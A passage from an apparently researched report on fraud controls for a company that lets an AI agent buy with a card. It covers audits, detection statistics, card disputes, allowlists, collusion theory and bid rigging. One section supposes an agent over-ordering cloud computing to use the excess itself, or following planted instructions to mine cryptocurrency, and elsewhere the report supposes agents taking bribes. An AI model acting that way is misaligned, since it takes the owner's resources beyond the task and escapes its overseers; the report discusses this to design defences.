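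Expecting an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after Olken's measurements, and he found no significant difference between the two groups. A company may get much of the benefit by telling employees and sellers that it will audit their transactions, if it audits often enough for them to believe it.

Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. With the same 8.5-point reduction, a $2,000 audit would pay for itself once it covered about $23,500 of spending. This assumes that theft is as common in the company as in the villages and that audits would reduce it as much, which is doubtful for a company with good records and honest staff. Olken's experiment also lasted only one project. He points out that officials who meet the same auditors repeatedly may find it easier to bribe them, and suggests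 rotating the auditors.

### How companies discover fraud

Internal audits uncovered only 15% of the workplace frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey. Tips uncovered 43%.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration of the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
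| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |

Frauds found through surveillance had lasted a median of six months, the shortest of any method, compared with seven for automated transaction monitoring and 24 for frauds that companies learned about from the police. But each method tends to find different frauds. A camera may quickly catch a cashier who steals from the till, but it won't show that a printing company pays kickbacks.

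ACFE's loss figures are less consistent than its duration figures. The highest median loss for any detection method is $890,000 in its chart but $500,000 in its statistical table, so the durations are a safer basis for comparing the methods.

Vendors supplied 11% of the tips, so they helped expose roughly 5% of all the frauds. A supplier might report a manager who demanded a kickback, or one who kept rejecting its cheaper bids. An allowlist makes it easy to invite such reports because it lists the sellers to contact. The company should also invite reports from sellers that lost the business.

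Employees supplied 55% of the tips. A company that replaces its purchasing and accounting clerks with agents has fewer people who might notice a strange invoice and report it. It could program the agents to send alerts, but an agent that works from false records may not detect anything unusual.

The reports should go to someone outside purchasing. Olken tested this indirectly by giving villagers anonymous comment forms about the road projects. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by an estimated five to nine percentage points. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, there was no measurable effect and the comments were more favourable, probably because the heads chose people who supported the project.

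ACFE also compared victims that had a particular control when the fraud occurred with victims that didn't.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
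| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

ACFE describes these differences as associations. The written code of conduct in the last row, for example, is unlikely to halve a company's losses by itself. Companies with a code probably have many other controls too, and any of those could explain the difference. The survey also includes only frauds that happened, so its figures don't reflect frauds that a control prevented altogether. None of the 18 controls in the survey was a three-way match.

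Small companies are much less likely to have these controls. Among victims with fewer than 100 employees, 24% had a hotline and 16% used surprise audits, compared with 85% and 52% of larger ones. Management review was more common among the small companies, at 41%. A small company that gives an agent a card could start by having a manager who doesn't place orders review each month's charges.

### What a card dispute can recover

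A company that pays by card can dispute a charge, which means asking the card network to take the money back from the seller. The time limit depends on the complaint. The table shows the main limits in Stripe's *Issuing disputes*.

| Complaint | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Goods didn't arrive or didn't match their description | 110 days from the expected delivery | Similar |
| Seller charged the wrong amount | 110 days from the charge | 80 days from the charge |
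| Seller had no valid approval for the charge, or took more than the approved amount | 65 days from the charge | 80 days from the charge |

Stripe also marks a dispute as expired if the company hasn't submitted it within 110 days of the transaction clearing. If goods have a long delivery time, the company may have fewer than 110 days from the expected delivery to submit a dispute.

The dispute process suits an honest buyer with good records. Suppose the printer charges $2,500 for 5,000 brochures and delivers 3,000. The company must first try to settle with the printer. If that fails, it can dispute $1,000 for the 2,000 missing brochures. It can submit the dispute only once and can't add evidence later, so the warehouse's count from the day of delivery is valuable. The process typically takes 30 to 90 days.

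Stripe's *Dispute reasons* includes no category for a price that the buyer accepted and later found too high. A company could claim that the amount was wrong, but the printer would win by proving that it had charged the agreed price. If a seller charges more than the approved amount, the company can dispute only the excess, and even that dispute may fail if the seller stayed within its permitted margin or its type of business is exempt from such disputes.

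Calling the charge fraudulent probably wouldn't help either. Visa and Mastercard define fraud as a charge that the cardholder denies taking part in, and Stripe says that someone who took part because of a scam must dispute the charge on other grounds. US rules generally limit a cardholder's liability to $50, even on a business card, when someone without authority uses the card. But a company that gives an agent a card has probably authorized it to buy.

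Collusion removes most of the protection that card disputes still offer. If an insider signed for 8,000 brochures, the printer can show the signature as proof of delivery. A corrupted agent has no reason to file a dispute.

Collusion also tends to last longer than the dispute deadlines. Suppose the printer charges $4,000 a month, including $1,500 for brochures it never delivers, for 14 months, the median duration of billing schemes in ACFE's survey. The company loses $21,000. When it discovers the scheme, only the last three or four charges are less than 110 days old, so it could recover at most $6,000, and only by persuading the card network that its own delivery records were false.

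### Approving, rebidding and inspecting sellers

Having someone outside purchasing approve each new seller is meant to guard against fictitious vendors and hidden family ties like the one in the drum case. The argument for it is based on such schemes, because no controlled study seems to have measured how much fraud it prevents.

Periodic rebidding means asking sellers to compete for the work again, perhaps once a year. If an outside printer offers to do the $4,000 job for $2,500, the company saves $1,500 per order, whether the old price came from a kickback, greed or carelessness. The company has to invite sellers from outside the allowlist, or the approved ones will compete only with each other. An insider can still rig the contest by leaking rival bids, as Kail did for Platfora. The evidence from Buenos Aires supports comparing prices, but it doesn't come from a test of rebidding. A rule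 that requires bids is also little use if nobody enforces it. Olken reports that auditors in Java found 38% of villages hadn't followed the bidding procedures properly.

A contract can also give the buyer the right to inspect the seller's records. In the drum case, an inspection might have turned up the handwritten kickback tickets and shown that the supplier had billed for more drums than it shipped. Someone other than the employee who deals with the seller has to request the inspection, and a careful thief may keep the real figures elsewhere. Amazon or a large cloud provider is unlikely to grant a small company this right. Asking the local printer for it is more realistic, and a refusal would be useful to know about before adding the printer to the allowlist.

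## How much of a budget an allowlist protects

An allowlist protects the whole budget from fictitious vendors, but it guarantees no protection from an approved seller, which could in principle take everything up to the card's limit. How much a dishonest seller actually takes depends on how much business it gets, how much of its billing is false and how long the fraud goes unnoticed.

### A formula for the loss

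The owner's loss can be estimated by multiplying four numbers. The formula is illustrative arithmetic for the example company, not a published estimate:

L = B × w × f × T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Monthly budget | $10,000 |
| w | Share of the budget spent at the dishonest seller | 0.5 |
| f | False share of that seller's bills | 0.3 |
| T | Months until someone discovers the fraud | 14 |
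| L | Owner's total loss | $21,000 |

In this example, the agent spends $5,000 a month at the printer and loses $1,500 of it to undelivered brochures or inflated prices. The fraud is assumed to last 14 months, the median for billing schemes in ACFE's survey.

The company spends $140,000 in that time, so it loses 15% and gets what it paid for with the other 85%. It gets that 85% because, in this example, the other four sellers are honest and the printer delivers enough real work to avoid suspicion, not because of the allowlist.

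The formula also treats the theft as steady, which may be wrong. A thief might start with small sums and take larger ones later, so early detection could save more than the formula predicts. In ACFE's survey, frauds that victims caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $100,000 for those that lasted seven to twelve months.

The same arithmetic works for sellers that overcharge on their own account and for an intruder who takes over a seller's account.

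| Who takes the money | Share of budget affected | False share of bills | Months | Loss | Share of spending lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious vendor outside the list | 0% | 100% | Any | $0 | 0% |
| Printer that colludes with an employee | 50% | 30% | 14 | $21,000 | 15% |
| Approved sellers that all overcharge | 100% | 10% | 12 | $12,000 | 10% |
| Intruder in an approved seller's account | 100% | 100% | 1 | $10,000 | 100% |

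The 10% overcharge is about as large as the lasting fall in hospital prices in Buenos Aires after the city began to compare them. The 12-month period is based on the assumption that the company asks for new bids once a year. The intruder has no reason to leave any money behind, but the real seller should soon notice the missing income. If that takes a month, the card's limit keeps the loss to $10,000, apart from over-captures, and the company would still be well within the time limit for disputing the charges.

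### What the insider gains

A seller that joins a fraud wants a share of the money. If s is the fraction of the false billing that the seller keeps, the insider's gain is:

(1 − s) × L

With s at 0.5, the employee who colludes with the printer gains $10,500. This split is realistic, since the IRS says the two main suppliers in the drum case kept half. Without the allowlist, he could send the $21,000 to his own fictitious vendor and keep nearly all of it. The allowlist therefore cuts his gain by about half, but the owner still loses $21,000.

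Whether the owner benefits depends on how the employee reacts. If $10,500 isn't worth the risk to him, he stays honest and the owner saves the full $21,000. But if he needs $21,000 to pay a debt, he has to double the false billing to $42,000, and the owner loses more than with a fictitious vendor.

| Seller's cut | Insider's gain from $21,000 of false bills | False bills needed for the insider to gain $21,000 |
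|---|---|---|
| None (fictitious vendor) | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| 25% | $15,750 | $28,000 |
| 50% | $10,500 | $42,000 |
| 75% | $5,250 | $84,000 |

The last figure is more than the $70,000 that the company pays the printer in 14 months. A thief whose partner demanded such a large share would therefore have to give up, find another seller or spend more at the printer.

### The theory of costly bribes

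Economists have studied how an owner can make such deals unattractive. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that secret coalitions can greatly reduce an organization's efficiency by weakening supervision and communication.

The basic model has an owner, a worker who knows his own costs, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence of those costs. If the work is cheap, the worker wants the supervisor to hide the evidence so that the owner keeps overpaying. In the brochure example, the printer is the worker and the employee who checks its bills is the supervisor.

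Tirole (1992), in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, added a cost to the bribe. Suppose each dollar that the printer pays is worth only k dollars to the employee, where k is between 0 and 1. The rest might go on disguising the payment, or the employee might have to take the bribe in a form he values less than cash. The owner can then outbid the printer by offering the employee a reward for evidence of overbilling, as long as:

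reward > k × the most the printer would pay

If k is 1, the printer can offer the employee its whole $1,500 monthly excess as a bribe, and the owner would have to pay a reward at least as large as the amount she saves. If k is 0.6, a $1,500 bribe is worth $900 to the employee, so a $1,000 reward would be worth more to them.

But a single reward has to compete with the whole series of bribes. An employee who expects the fraud to last 14 months would value the printer's best offer at 0.6 × $21,000, or $12,600. If the printer insists on keeping half of the excess, the figure drops to $6,300.

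In this kind of model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. A real employee might invent a shortage to collect the reward, so the owner should pay only for proof that someone else can check, such as a recount of a delivery.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort later linked the cost of bribery to the amount at stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's dislike of risk. If the supervisor didn't mind risk, the owner could let him keep the profit left over. For example, she could give the employee a fixed $2,500 for each brochure order and let him keep whatever he didn't spend, so any overcharge would reduce what he kept. But most people want extra pay for taking such a risk, and this employee would also be tempted to buy the cheapest brochures he could find.

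Another remedy is to set the possible accomplices against each other. A review by Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, describes research in which the owner sees only a combined report and can't tell who supplied which part. The owner then can't use this remedy, which makes collusion easier. A company that looks only at the card's monthly total has a similar problem, which the separate records in a three-way match avoid.

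The theory is harder to apply to an AI agent. An agent has no salary, so it isn't obvious what reward would outweigh a bribe. The value of k could be close to zero if the seller can offer only cash and the agent has no account to receive it, or close to 1 if the seller offers something the agent can use immediately. The models are mathematical, so they don't supply a measured value for either case.

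### When the purchase is itself the reward

An agent trying to get computing power rather than cash may not need a kickback. The cloud-hosting provider on the example company's allowlist sells computing power, so the agent can order more than the company needs and use the excess itself.

Suppose the agent spends $3,000 a month at the cloud provider, of which the company's work requires $2,100. At $0.50 per machine-hour, the remaining $900 buys 1,800 hours, enough to keep two and a half machines running day and night. Over 14 months, the company pays $12,600 for computing it didn't want:

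$10,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 14 = $12,600

The provider is honest and earns only its normal price, so it takes no cut of the diverted money. The agent therefore gets the full benefit despite the allowlist. The usual checks of price, delivery and usage show nothing wrong.

This could happen even if the agent had no ambitions of its own. An outsider could plant false instructions that make it rent machines to mine cryptocurrency, which turns an approved purchase into money. A careless agent might also rent far more than its task required. A human thief could do something similar to the outsider if the office-supplies dealer sells gift cards.

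To catch this, the company has to ask what each machine is for, because the spending records would show only a larger cloud bill, which a growing company might expect. It could require the agent to attach every rental to a job that an employee has approved, and have separate software shut down any machine without an approved job. It could also control who can log in to the machines, so that neither an outsider nor the agent can use them for anything else.

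### Long lists and corrupt sellers

A longer list gives a dishonest buyer more potential accomplices. Suppose each approved seller has an independent 2% chance of being willing to join a fraud. The chance that at least one of n sellers is willing is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each approved seller independently has a 2% chance of committing fraud, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% for five sellers and 33% for 20. The 2% is an assumption chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, not an estimate from data.

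The length of the list matters much less when the buyer is honest and so isn't looking for a corrupt seller. Suppose any seller on the list could do the $5,000 of monthly work, and a corrupt one would add the same $1,500 of false charges with or without an accomplice. An honest buyer who picks a seller at random has a 2% chance of picking a corrupt one, however long the list is, while a colluding buyer finds a corrupt seller whenever there is one.

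| Approved sellers | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Average monthly loss with an honest buyer | Average monthly loss with a colluding buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $30 | $30 |
| 5 | 9.6% | $30 | $144 |
| 10 | 18.3% | $30 | $274 |
| 20 | 33.2% | $30 | $499 |

The real chances are unlikely to be independent. If bribery is common in the printing trade, several printers may be willing at once. An insider can also pressure every seller in the same way, by offering more orders or threatening to take them away. In the drum case, about 31% of the loss came through vendors other than the two main suppliers. Removing those two from an allowlist might have shifted more of the fraud to the others.

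### Short lists and competition

Short lists seem better in the table, but it leaves out their effect on prices. Sellers that know they face few rivals may charge more and can more easily agree not to compete.

The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organization that advises on economic policy, covers such agreements in its guidelines on bid rigging. In bid rigging, companies that should be competing for a contract secretly decide who will win it. The guidelines focus on public purchasing, but the OECD considers the risks relevant to private buyers too.

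If the example company has two approved printers, one could quote $4,000 for the $2,500 job while the other quotes $4,300 to make the first quote look competitive. The OECD calls this cover bidding. The printers could also take turns winning, or one could agree not to bid in return for a subcontract.

The OECD lists several conditions that make bid rigging easier, including a small number of sellers, similar products, and regular, predictable orders. An agent that requests the same brochures from the same two printers on the first of every month creates all three of these. A corrupt insider can help the printers keep colluding, for example by warning them when a new competitor is about to bid.

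When buyers invite particular companies to bid, the OECD recommends inviting as many as possible, and not always the same ones. It prefers that buyers check bidders' suitability during the purchase instead of beforehand, because companies on an approved list may collude. If there is a list, the OECD recommends letting suppliers join it easily at any time, even during a purchase.

The company can follow that advice without making it easier for a fictitious vendor to join the allowlist. It could accept quotes from any printer but allow card payments to a new one only after an employee outside purchasing had checked it, which would keep the allowlist short without limiting competition.

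The company could also vary the size and timing of its orders, as the OECD suggests, and avoid telling sellers who else is bidding. An agent could easily do both if instructed to.

A rough comparison suggests that competition matters more than the extra risk of corruption. In the table, going from five sellers to 20 costs about $355 a month if the buyer is dishonest, or about $35 a month on average if one buyer in ten would collude. The longer list would more than make up for that average cost if it lowered the price of the $5,000 of work by 1%.

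The OECD's guidelines offer advice and don't measure how much each extra bidder saves, so even this small saving isn't certain. The comparison also assumes that the agent takes advantage of the extra offers, but AI buyers in Microsoft's simulated marketplace chose worse when they had more results to consider. The company could have ordinary software collect all the quotes and pass only the best few to the agent.

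### Caps on each seller and faster detection

A spending cap for each seller limits how much one corrupt seller can take. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) studies industries that try to win over their regulators, and concludes that the organizational response is to reduce how much an interest group stands to gain or lose from regulation. A cap similarly reduces how much a corrupt seller can gain by winning over an employee.

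The cap has to be close to what the company needs. In the example, the printer does $3,500 of real work a month and adds $1,500 of false charges. A $5,000 cap would allow all of the false charges, but a $4,000 cap would leave room for only $500 of them if the printer kept doing all the real work.

| Monthly cap on the printer | Loss if the fraud lasts 14 months | Loss if the fraud lasts 3 months |
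|---|---|---|
| None | $21,000 | $4,500 |
| $4,000 | $7,000 | $1,500 |

The printer could get around the cap by delivering less. If it billed $4,000 for $2,800 of work, the company would lose $1,200 a month, or $16,800 over 14 months. But the company would also get $700 less work than it needed each month, so someone would be more likely to complain.

Caps also force a dishonest insider to recruit more sellers. If no seller can add more than $500 a month in false charges, an insider who wants to divert $1,500 a month needs three corrupt sellers. If each seller again has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that a list of five includes at least three corrupt sellers is about 1 in 13,000, compared with about 1 in 140 for a list of 20. Caps therefore work best with a short list, though these odds are too optimistic if one insider can pressure several sellers, as DiNoto did.

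But a cap can hurt competition. The OECD warns that limiting how much of a contract one bidder can win may discourage companies from bidding or help them divide the work among themselves, though it can also stop one seller from dominating later contracts. If the best printer reaches its cap, the agent may have to use a more expensive one, so an employee should be able to check an order and raise the cap for it.

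Faster detection avoids this disadvantage. Cutting detection time from 14 months to three reduces the loss by 79% with no change to the list or the caps. Outsiders can help the company's own checks. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, examined hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge a regulator that sides too closely with an industry. The value of the hearings depended partly on how effective these watchdogs were. In the example, a printer that lost the company's business could be such a watchdog.

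### Numbers that are missing for AI agents

The owner sets the monthly budget, and card records show how much goes to each seller. The other inputs are much less certain for an AI agent.

| Input | Source of the value used above | How an AI agent might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the buyer colludes | Assumption of one in ten | Nobody knows how often an agent would accept a bribe |
| Seller's cut | Drum case | An agent might settle for less, or need no accomplice |
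| False share of bills | Assumption of 30% | An agent might approve much larger false bills at once |
| Time until discovery | Human frauds in ACFE's survey | Complete records could shorten it, or fewer human witnesses could lengthen it |
| Share of sellers willing to cheat | Assumption of 2% | Sellers might cheat software more readily than people |

The $21,000 is therefore an example of how the inputs combine, not a forecast for a company that gives an agent a card.

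A company can measure some of the inputs itself. Counting every delivery for a few months would show how much of the printer's billing is for goods that never arrived. To estimate the time until discovery, a manager could arrange for the printer to bill for 500 brochures that it doesn't send, without telling the agent or the employees who check the bills. If nobody has objected after three months, a fraudulent bill of that size could probably go unnoticed for at least as long.
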